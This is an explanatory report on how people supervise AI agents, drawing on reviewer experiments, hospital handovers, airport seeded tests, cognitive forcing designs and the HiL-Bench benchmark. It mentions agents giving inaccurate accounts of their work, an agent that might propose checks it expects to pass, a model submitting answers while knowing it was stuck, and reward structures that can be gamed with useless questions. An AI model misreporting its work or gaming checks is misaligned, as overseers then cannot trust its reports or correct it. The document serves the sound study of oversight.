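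The researchers report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual results vary, with a slight correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A minus sign here means the new interface had the lower average.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
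|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Share of all judgements that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7, when people accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

For example, people who spotted a wrong answer did so 41 seconds faster on average with the new interface. The standard deviation of these times was about 62 seconds. Dividing 41 by 62 gives about 0.66, which the correction reduces to 0.65.

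All three results are uncertain because the study had so few participants. The interval for time includes zero, so the new interface may not have saved any time, and the interval for confidence only just excludes zero.

Accuracy rose slightly with the new interface, from 35 correct judgements out of 48 to 37, but this group apparently didn't catch any more errors. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The two extra correct judgements came from right answers, which people wrongly rejected less often than they did with the ordinary trace.

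The interface made participants more confident when they missed an error, possibly because of its green ticks. The researchers prepared the display by hand and followed the agent's own account, so it showed a tick even for requirements that the trace wrongly recorded as met. One participant who accepted a wrong answer explained that the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense.

Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. This may have hidden a difference between the two interfaces, because people who work out the answer themselves depend less on the display. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life, so a busy supervisor would probably depend on the display more.

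### Checks that couldn't reveal the error

People can also check finished work and learn nothing about the error in it. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far programmers got in each task of their experiment. The programmers nearly always did some checking and were usually confident in the result, but they left most of the silent defects unfixed.

| How far people got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
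| Did some checking beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects in other ways, which brings the total to 28. The largest drop was from checking anything to checking something specific to the task. In 23 tasks, people did only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.

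One task was to add up a gym member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the error. Testing a $50 charge with a $50 refund would, because the total should be zero and the faulty code would return $50. That test takes seconds to run, but someone has to think of checking refunds first.

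Programming skill seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Confidence was not correspondingly lower among less experienced participants. People who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did, so delegating work may not teach people how to review it.

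People were almost equally confident whether they had fixed the defect or missed it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 out of 5 for defects they caught and 3.5 for those they missed. These ratings were useful mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person, because some people rate themselves highly on everything.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time probably went on fixing the code, so this doesn't show that slower reviews catch more. In the successful tasks, people also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that measured oversight by counting clicks and keystrokes could therefore miss its most careful reviewers.

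A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. In some tasks, the agent's code failed the required test and a comment explained the problem. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect came in the next task, and one of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between.

The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. People also fixed about four in ten silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure in that round. The result justifies investigating whether a single success is enough to make people relax, but it can't show how quickly their attention fades.

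People fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second. Between the halves, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had turned out. They then did extra checks as often as before, but the checks were more likely to produce useful evidence, and people were better at recognising what it meant. Practice could explain some of this improvement. People's confidence barely changed, even though many had just learned that they had handed in faulty work.

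### Quick checks in the laboratory

Specialists often know a quick check for a particular kind of error. In another task at the laboratory that Passi and Singh visited, agents had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as *stance*, when the leg is on the ground, or *swing*, when it is in the air. The lead researcher began by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't alternate, something went wrong before the labelling started.

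This check takes a few seconds and doesn't require reading the agent's code, but it can't catch every error. For example, Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label can shift by one video frame. The code runs and the lines on the plot still alternate, but each label describes the wrong moment. The researcher would need a different check to find that error, such as comparing a few labels with the original video.

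Passi and Singh recommend that developers let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. This would help a reviewer who already suspects a particular figure. They also advise against relying on an explanation the agent writes afterwards. Their fieldwork shows how errors can survive a reasonable review, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. The laboratory's staff were also testing agents, so they had more time and reason to investigate than most supervisors do.

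### How hospitals hand over patients

Doctors face a similar problem when they hand their patients to a colleague who wasn't there during the shift. They often overestimate how much the colleague has understood. In *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010) interviewed junior doctors at a children's hospital about 72 patients. In 60% of cases, the most important piece of information about a patient hadn't got through, although the doctor going off duty believed it had. Both sides still rated the handovers highly.

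The incoming doctor picked up 65% of the tasks and 69% of the advice about what might happen next, but only 38% of the background items. An agent's summary that lists only actions would leave out the background that people most often lose, such as why the agent treated two companies as one client.

Many hospitals now use a structure called I-PASS. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor restates the important points so that the outgoing doctor can correct any misunderstanding.

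*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) tested I-PASS across 10,740 patient admissions in nine hospitals. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and harm caused by errors fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100. Spoken handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before, so the improvement didn't depend on longer conversations.

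The study compared each hospital before and after the change, with no control group, so something else could have reduced the errors. Harm that better care couldn't have prevented stayed about the same, which makes a general change in the patients or the record-keeping less likely. But errors fell clearly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included training, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so the results can't show how much the structure itself contributed.

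A later study had similar results in a wider range of hospitals. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, followed 32 hospitals and found that harmful events related to handovers fell by 47%. The share of spoken handovers in which the receiver gave a good restatement rose from 31% to 83%. The study relied on doctors' reports of harmful events, which are weaker evidence than the earlier study's systematic review of patient records.

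The evidence for repeating a message back is more direct. In *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, laboratory staff phoned people with urgent test results and asked them to repeat the results back. This revealed 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5%) and took an average of 12.8 seconds per call. Each error caught therefore took about six minutes of staff time, which is very little if the error could lead to the wrong treatment.

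Software could adapt each part of I-PASS. The right-hand column is a suggestion, since these hospital studies didn't involve AI agents.

| Part of I-PASS | In a hospital | In an agent's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How ill the patient is | How much harm an unnoticed mistake could do, and how long the person has to undo it |
| Patient summary | What has happened and the current plan | The result, compared with the request |
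| Action list | What the next doctor needs to do | Decisions and checks left for the supervisor |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong and how to respond | Problems that could appear later and how to fix them |
| Synthesis by the receiver | The next doctor restates the main points | The supervisor restates the main open question or decision |

Restating may be even more useful at the start of a task, when the agent receives its instructions. Before it touches the shared drive, the agent could write, "I'll delete a file only if an identical copy exists elsewhere, and I'll treat each company name as a separate client." The manager can then correct a misunderstanding in one sentence, before the agent has moved thousands of files.

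At the end, the agent could ask the manager to restate an important point in their own words, such as which contracts still need a decision. Doing this after every small job would be tedious, and managers would soon paste in the agent's sentence. It makes more sense when a misunderstanding could cause serious harm.

Repeating a message shows only that the receiver has understood it. A doctor can correctly repeat a wrong blood test result, and a manager can accurately restate a false summary, so the manager still needs a way to check the work.

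### A summary for the shared drive

Suppose the manager told the agent to delete only the 1,340 copies in "contracts_old" and then went into another meeting. The agent finishes and writes, "I removed the duplicates and sorted your contracts by client." That is broadly accurate, but it gives the manager nothing to check. A more useful summary could look like this:

| Part | What the manager sees |
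|---|---|
| Result compared with the request | *Remove duplicates:* deleted 1,340 files, each with an identical copy elsewhere. *Sort the contracts by client:* moved 2,150 contracts into 84 client folders. The 60 old contracts with no copy are still in "contracts_old" and need your decision. |
| Assumptions | Harlow Group is the same client as Harlow Ltd, so its 46 contracts are in the Harlow Ltd folder. |
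| Not checked | The text of 38 scanned contracts, which the agent sorted by filename. Whether any documents contain links to the files' old locations. |
| Departures from your instructions | Left 12 password-protected contracts unsorted. Renamed 25 files, which you hadn't asked for, to avoid duplicate names within a folder. |
| Best single check | Are Harlow Group and Harlow Ltd the same client? If not, 46 contracts are in the wrong folder. (A link opens the list.) |

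Software should supply the numbers by comparing the drive before and after the work, because agents' own reports are often inaccurate. The summary has no green ticks. Anything the software hasn't verified belongs under "Not checked", even if the agent is confident about it.

The departures need their own row because a manager who reads "sorted your contracts" will assume the agent sorted all of them. Renaming 25 files may be harmless, but a colleague who searches for an old filename tomorrow won't find it.

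The best single check is the one most likely to reveal a harmful error for the time it takes. Deleting files could do more damage than misfiling them, but the software has already confirmed that every deleted file has an identical copy. The better check is whether the two Harlow companies are the same client, because the agent only guessed that they were and the manager may know the answer immediately.

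A general check would be much less likely to find this mistake. If the manager opened five of the 2,150 sorted contracts at random, they would have only about a 10% chance of seeing at least one from Harlow Group, and they would also have to notice that it was in the wrong folder. Like the test with an equal charge and refund, the question about Harlow is quick and checks for a specific possible error.

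However, the agent can list only the assumptions it has identified, and an agent rewarded for convincing reports might suggest a check it expects its work to pass. A second model could instead propose the check from the original request and the record of changes, without seeing the agent's summary. For example, it might find that one client folder contains contracts with two different company names.

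## Ways to keep reviewers attentive

A summary can point to the check most worth making, but a tired or distracted manager may still skip it. To keep people attentive when they review an AI system's multi-step work, researchers have tried planted errors, feedback and questions that force reviewers to think. Most of the other evidence comes from airports, hospitals and security warnings.

| Technique | Where the evidence comes from | Main cost |
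|---|---|---|
| Questions or waits before an answer | Advice from a simulated AI; AI plans for writing tasks | Time, even on harmless requests |
| Warnings that change appearance | Security warnings and app permissions | Screens that are harder to learn |
| Designs that draw the eye to one fact | Pop-up dialogs | Less attention for other facts |
| Seeded tests | Airports and laboratory searches; one-off experiments with coding agents | False alarms and possible loss of trust |
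| Feedback on missed cases | Laboratory searches; one experiment with a coding agent | Someone has to know the right answer |
| Rotation | Common practice at airports | The new person lacks context |
| A second reviewer | Breast screening and laboratory searches | Up to twice the reviewing time |
| Practice by hand | Proposals modelled on pilots' training | Slower work |

### Making people think before they accept

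A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people reason about a decision before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. It identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

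In one forcing design, people answered first and could change their answer after seeing the suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. All three worked about equally well.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
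| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing designs made people less likely to follow bad advice, but on questions where the advice was bad, they still did worse than people with no AI. The designs also didn't improve overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and about 67% with a forcing design.

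That matters for agents because most of their requests are harmless. If the same changes applied to 1,000 requests, 30 of them bad, forcing would lead to about six more correct decisions on bad requests and 49 fewer on harmless ones. Forcing would be worthwhile only if approving a bad request did more than eight times as much harm as refusing a harmless one. It would clearly be worthwhile for a request to delete the only copy of a contract, but not for one to rename a folder.

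Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). Those who liked and trusted their design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its approval screen by user ratings could therefore end up with one that leads reviewers to catch fewer errors.

The benefit also depended on how much people enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*. When the AI was wrong, people high in this trait found the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing, up from 2% without it. Other people improved from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance. But both groups became much better at spotting the ingredient the AI had missed. A supervisor who only has to notice that a request is wrong may therefore benefit from forcing even if they don't enjoy effortful thinking.

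A later experiment used a task closer to supervising an agent. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental load, though participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful. Combining the two may have been no better than using one, and may even have been worse.

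On the shared drive, the agent could show its plan and ask, "What does this plan assume about old contracts?" One such question before a large deletion is easier to justify than a questionnaire before every command. People may get used to the question and type anything to get past it. The meal experiment took 15 minutes on average, which is too short to test this.

### Changing how a warning looks

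Varying a warning's appearance can slow habituation. In the brain scans by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, the response to a warning weakened much less when its appearance kept changing.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), by Vance, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues, reports a three-week field experiment in which participants saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their phones. They heeded the warnings less and less over time, but the decline was much smaller for those whose warnings changed appearance. In a five-day laboratory experiment, attention partly recovered overnight.

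These results are encouraging for agents, since their permission prompts usually look identical. But changing a prompt's appearance won't help a supervisor who has learned that Allow is nearly always right, or one who lacks a fact needed for the decision. If every prompt looks different, people may take longer to find the information they need and may not recognise a fake prompt. A designer could vary the frame and keep the facts and buttons in the same place.

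Other designs direct attention to the part of the message that should decide the answer. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues had people respond to the same pop-up repeatedly, then changed the text in one field. With an ordinary pop-up, the share of people who responded to the change was about a third as large after many repetitions as after few. When people had to interact with the field before continuing, extra repetition didn't reduce that share.

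To approve a deletion on a shared drive, a manager might have to tap the line "60 contracts have no other copy". This takes a second or two, but the software has to pick out the line that matters. If it highlights the folder's name instead, it could draw attention away from the 60 contracts.

### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airports have long used seeded tests. In *threat image projection*, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners press a button when they see a threat, and the software immediately tells them whether it was fictional. If it was, they check the bag again without the inserted image. The software also tells screeners when they miss an inserted threat.

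*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on the fictional items also did better on the real ones. But screeners found a larger share of the fictional items than of the real ones, so a score of 90% doesn't mean a screener would find 90% of real weapons.

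Scoring a screener fairly takes many tests, because some images are much harder than others. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per person gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the individual, which took 214 tests on average. The number of tests needed rose as average scores passed 90%, because the tests no longer separated good screeners from very good ones. Some of the improvement in scores may have come from screeners recognising old images.

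Seeded tests might also make people more alert, but the evidence comes mainly from laboratories. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which students searched for rare letters among similar shapes. They found 68.0% of the letters in ordinary searches and 75.6% when the researchers mixed in extra searches that always contained one. False alarms didn't clearly increase. In another experiment, people got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the extra searches. The benefit seemed to come from expecting targets more often, not from the feedback alone.

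A burst of tests may help for a while. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which airport screeners searched five sets of X-rays. They did better on the fourth set, which had many more weapons than the others, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites research in which the effect faded within a few dozen searches, which is a reason to spread tests out.

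Tests can also make people more suspicious without making them better at telling good cases from bad. Chen and Howe compared two ways to use the same amount of reviewing time on simulated mammograms. Either two people read each image, or one person read it along with many planted cases, which raised the share of images containing a tumour from 4% to 44%. With planted cases, people found more tumours but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with tumours from those without stayed about the same. Each method had only 13 or 14 initial readers, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

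### One seeded test a day

Suppose a supervisor gets 50 requests a day, and one in 1,000 is bad. A bad request then arrives about once every 20 working days. Adding one fake bad request a day as a test raises the share of bad requests from 0.1% to about 2% (1.05 of every 51).

After 40 working days, the supervisor has seen 40 tests and about two bad requests that weren't tests. If they caught 30 of the tests, their detection rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 86%. Collecting 40 real cases would take more than three years, and people might never discover the ones the supervisor approved.

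The interval is still wide. If the supervisor caught only 24 of the next 40 tests, the rate would fall to 60%, but chance could easily explain the drop. A team of ten could collect 40 results in four days, which would give a quick estimate for the team but little information about any one member.

The tests also have to cover different kinds of bad request. If they were split evenly among five kinds, such as deletions, leaks and unauthorised payments, the supervisor would see only eight of each in 40 days. Catching six out of eight is also 75%, but the confidence interval runs from 41% to 93%. If all 40 tests were deletions, the result would be little evidence of how well the supervisor catches leaks, and the supervisor might become more alert only to deletions.

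One test a day is more useful for measuring attention than for raising it. In the experiment where detection rose to 75.6%, a quarter of the searches were planted. If only 2% of requests are bad, they are still rare enough for people to miss many of them.

The software has to make each test harmless, as Anthropic did by changing only the text on the screen. A system for everyday use should also reveal the test as soon as the supervisor answers, then show the real request it replaced. Otherwise, an agent might wait for an answer that the supervisor thinks they have already given.

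*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes seeded tests for the staff who oversee AI companies' own agents. A company would plant flaws, such as code with a hidden back door, and measure how many got past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Outside testers have already planted flaws to test some of the monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published equivalent for the people who review what the monitors flag. They warn that such tests probably overstate how often reviewers catch real flaws, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

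### Feedback and rotation

A supervisor who approves a harmful action may never learn that it was harmful, especially if it leaks data without breaking anything. Seeded tests solve this problem because their right answers are known in advance. After a miss, the software could show the supervisor the fact that should have changed the decision, such as "This file contains the raw invoices, but you had allowed only totals."

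The evidence that feedback itself helps is mixed. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers caught more silent defects after seeing their earlier results, though practice may explain some of the improvement. Becker and colleagues attribute the improvement in their study mainly to how often people expected a target. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that discovering an AI had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". But people may be more careful only briefly after a visible failure, so a single lesson probably isn't enough.

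Rotation gives people a break before their attention fades. Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied usually changed position about every 20 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people who supervise agents should also rotate between tasks, take enforced breaks and share long jobs in shifts.

Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, which is a reason to try rotating supervisors. But they missed most of them even near the start, so rotation could prevent only some of the misses. A new supervisor also may not know, for example, that the legal department still needs the old contracts. Airports largely avoid this problem because a screener can judge a bag without knowing about the previous one. Rotation therefore suits self-contained requests better than decisions that depend on an hour of earlier work.

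### A second reviewer

Two reviewers should catch more bad requests than one, but how many more depends on how often they miss the same ones. Suppose each catches 75% of bad requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 6% of bad requests will get past both. If the second reviewer also misses 80% of the requests the first one missed, 20% will.

When two people review the same request, each may take less care because the other will be checking. If this lowers both detection rates to 50%, together they will miss 25% of bad requests even if their mistakes are unrelated. The company would then be paying two people to catch as many bad requests as one careful person who catches 75%.

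Breast Screen Victoria, an Australian screening service, has two radiologists read each mammogram and asks a third to settle disagreements. Chen and Howe cite laboratory evidence that when one person misses a rare target, a second person often misses it too. Becker and colleagues call the research inconclusive because one study found that a second reader reduced the low-prevalence effect and another found that it didn't.

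A company can make the two reviews more independent by hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second, or by giving the reviewers different evidence. For the contracts, one reviewer could compare the request with the manager's instructions while the other checks the list of files to be deleted. This takes too much time for routine commands but is reasonable for a large, irreversible deletion.

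An automated reviewer can act as the second reviewer at much lower cost, but it may make some of the same mistakes as a person, as happened in Anthropic's experiment. A company should therefore measure how many bad requests both reviewers miss, instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

### Practice without the agent

Even an attentive supervisor can't review work well if they no longer know what good work looks like. Mitchell and colleagues relate this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983: the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI."

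Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly work without the AI, as does *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 World Economic Forum opinion piece. The opinion piece compares this to the requirement that pilots regularly fly without autopilot. Neither source tested how much practice people need or whether it helps them catch an agent's mistakes.

Once a month, the manager could practice by sorting one client's contracts by hand before looking at the agent's version. This would also check the agent's work, since any difference would mean that either the agent had made a mistake or the manager had forgotten something. The exercise would take an hour that the agent was meant to save, so it makes sense only for skills the manager needs as a supervisor, such as knowing which contracts the company must keep, and not for skills like typing a deletion command.

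### When these methods backfire

Supervisors can avoid friction by turning off the prompts, as many Claude Code users already do. Suppose a forcing question raises the detection rate from 50% to 70% among supervisors who keep using it. If more than about 29% of all supervisors switch to a bypass mode because of the question, the group will catch fewer bad requests than before. Answering a 30-second question on all 50 daily requests would take 25 minutes, but using it only for the two riskiest would take one minute and give supervisors less reason to avoid it.

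Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) studied this with 83 airport screeners. In about one in six test images, the fictional item lay at an odd angle to everything around it, which made it easier to find. But the researchers estimate that removing these flaws would have raised the miss rate at the airport only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

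Easy tests distorted the scores much more. When the researchers excluded images of simple, uncluttered luggage, the detection rate fell by about ten percentage points. A company that tests supervisors only with blatant requests to erase a drive could also overestimate how well they catch bad requests. It could make harder tests by changing one important fact in a real request, such as where an attached file came from. It should also send tests at unpredictable times and use ordinary filenames.

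The objection about trust is harder to answer. A supervisor relies on approval requests being true, and seeded tests make some of them false. After enough tests, a supervisor might dismiss an alarming real request as another exercise. Refusing it would still block the action, but the supervisor might not investigate why the agent tried it. Buser and colleagues warn of the opposite mistake, in which screeners who see threats only in tests may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fictional item.

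Reviewers should know that tests exist, but not when they will come. Tests can still work when people know about them. Screeners know about threat image projection, and Chen and Howe's participants found more targets even though the researchers had told them about the planted cases. The tests should come from separate software, so that the agent never has to send its supervisor a false request. If a reviewer refuses a real request, the software should keep the agent's action blocked and help the reviewer find out what happened.

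Employers can also misuse the results. Mitchell and colleagues point out that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start focusing on raising their scores. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. At one test a day, a supervisor would need about ten months to reach the 214 tests that gave airport scores a reliability of 0.8. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a missed test to trigger a break, a change of task or more training. An employer could do this much sooner because an unnecessary break does little harm.

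## Training and testing an agent's judgement about when to ask

An attentive supervisor can help with a decision only if the agent passes it on. Researchers have begun to measure how well agents choose their questions and to train models to choose better ones.

### Tasks with missing details

In April 2026, the AI data company Scale AI published HiL-Bench, a set of 300 tasks that an agent can rarely complete without asking for help. Half involve changing software and half writing database queries. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, who describe the benchmark in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), started with tasks that leading models could usually solve. Specialists then removed or muddled three to five details in each, leaving 1,131 gaps in total.

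- *Missing information* accounts for 42% of the gaps. One task involves counting "quick pit stops" but doesn't define quick.
- *Ambiguous requests* account for 36%. A request about countries in the Middle East could cover different countries for different users.
- *Contradictions* account for 22%. One request is for statistics on schools in northern California, but it names schools in the south.

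The specialists chose details that an agent couldn't guess or look up. When reference models had no way to ask, they solved at most 5% of the tasks. Many gaps appear only once the work has started. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the databases, but only 11% when it had only the written request.

Agents put their questions to a simulated human, a second language model that has a list of the gaps and their answers. If a question targets one of the gaps, the agent gets the answer. Otherwise it gets the reply "irrelevant question". Very broad questions count as irrelevant, and a question about several gaps gets an answer to only one.

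In a comparison with human judgements, the simulated human recognised 91% of relevant questions. If its errors were independent, an agent that asked four relevant questions would have about a 31% chance of having at least one rejected, though the agent could rephrase and try again.

### How Ask-F1 works

HiL-Bench scores an agent's questions with a measure called *Ask-F1*. It combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that were relevant, with recall, the share of the gaps that the agent asked about:

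Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either is low. In the paper's example, a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions and finds four of them. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, but its precision is only 4/50, or 8%. Its score is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or about 14.5%, while an ordinary average would be 44%. An agent that found the same four gaps with five questions would score 80%, and one that asked a single good question would score 33%.

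Ask-F1 doesn't measure how much harm a wrong guess could do. If each relevant question finds a new gap, the score equals 2k / (n + m), where k is the number of gaps found, n the number of questions and m the number of gaps. One more question then raises the expected score only if its chance of being relevant is more than half the current score. To maximise its score, an agent at 80% should ask only if that chance is above 40%, whether the question is about naming a folder or deleting the only copy of a contract. Under the earlier cost-based rule, the agent should be much more willing to ask about the contract.

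### From the first results to the current leaderboard

The first models solved 75–89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts (Pass@3) when they had all the details, but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask. The table shows their results on the database tasks.

| | Questions per task | Relevant questions | Gaps found | Ask-F1 | Tasks solved (Pass@3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 | 54% | 61% | 58% | 39% |
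| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.6 | 36% | 59% | 44% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7 | 54% | 23% | 32% | 17% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1.0 | 55% | 14% | 22% | 5% |

The two GPT models rarely asked, while Gemini asked often but too broadly. The share of tasks solved understates how well the better models asked, because an agent has to find every gap to solve a task. If a model has a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, independently, it has a 14% chance of finding all four in one attempt. Its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts is 36%, close to the 39% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved.

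Claude sometimes noticed a problem but didn't ask about it. In *HiL-Bench*, a blog post about the research, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report that in nine of 20 failures of one class (45%), Claude recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. All 20 came from runs in which Claude had no way to ask, but when it could ask, it still did this in eight of 20.

Newer models do much better. These are selected entries from the leaderboard on December 5, 2026.

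| Rank | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.67 ± 4.17 |
| 2 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.33 ± 4.38 |
| 3 | Grok 4.7 | 76.00 ± 4.48 |
| 4 | Muse Ember 1.0 | 74.00 ± 4.64 |
| 5 | GPT 6.1 Terra | 68.00 ± 5.02 |
| 30 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.33 ± 5.62 |

Scale Labs' leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, describes both Pass@3 and Ask-F1 but doesn't label its score column. The scores are almost certainly Pass@3. Most of them correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 300 (79.67% is 239 tasks), and the margins of error are consistent with percentages of 300 tasks. GPT-5.3 Codex scores 4.33, close to its Pass@3 of 4% in the paper and far from its Ask-F1 of 28%.

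The explanatory text is older than the table. It still lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model, with a Pass@3 of 24%, while the table ranks it 30th, with a score of 38.33. Scale Labs doesn't explain the difference. Comparing the text's 24% with the table's top score of nearly 80% would therefore overstate the progress since April. Within the table, the best score is about twice that of Claude Opus 4.6.

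The margins of error are also too wide to show which of the top few models is best. Because 200 of the 300 tasks are public, newer models may have been trained on some of them.

For a part-time supervisor, the number of questions an agent asks matters as well as the result, but the table ranks agents by Pass@3, which measures only the result. An agent could ask 50 questions per task, more than any manager would tolerate, and still rank first. In the paper, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost the same share of tasks (21% and 20%), but their Ask-F1 scores were 30% and 43%.

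### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained a model to ask better questions using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the behavior that earned more reward. They trained separate versions of Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks.

1. The model works on a task and can question the simulated human at any point.
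2. Each question that targets a gap earns 0.3. Each irrelevant or repeated question loses 0.1.
3. At the end, the model earns the share of gaps it found, so four out of five adds 0.8.
4. Training adjusts the model towards the behavior with the highest total, and the process repeats.

The table applies these rewards to a task with five gaps.

| Behavior | Reward for questions | Reward for coverage | Total |
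|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks one relevant question | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Asks five questions and finds four gaps | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Asks 50 questions and finds four gaps | −3.4 | 0.8 | −2.6 |

The model gets no reward for solving the task, so it can increase its reward only by asking better questions. *HiL Bench*, Scale's copy of the paper, charts the results on 30 new tasks of each kind.

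| | Before training | Trained on the other kind of task | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-F1, database tasks | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Ask-F1, software tasks | 4% | 12% | 21% |
| Database tasks solved | 11% | – | 24% |
| Software tasks solved | 1% | – | 7% |

Better questions led to more solved tasks, but the test sets were so small that the gains were about four more database tasks and two more software tasks.

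Trinh and colleagues consider the transfer between the two kinds of task their strongest evidence that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it can't resolve alone. It may have, but a simpler explanation is that it just learned to use the question tool more often and to ask about one detail at a time. The untrained model scored only 4% on software tasks, so these two habits could have raised its score on both kinds.

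Every training task also contained at least three gaps, so the model could have learned to expect gaps in every task and might pester a manager who had given complete instructions. Adding some complete tasks and counting the questions the model asks on them would test this.

The reward also penalizes useless questions only lightly. In a task with five gaps, a question that finds a new gap adds 0.3 for the question and 0.2 for coverage, while a useless question subtracts 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever a question has more than a one-in-six chance of finding a new gap, so a model could ask five useless questions for each useful one without losing reward. That many useless questions may be fine with a simulated human, but they are far too many for a manager in a meeting. Raising the penalty to 0.5 would raise the threshold to one in two.

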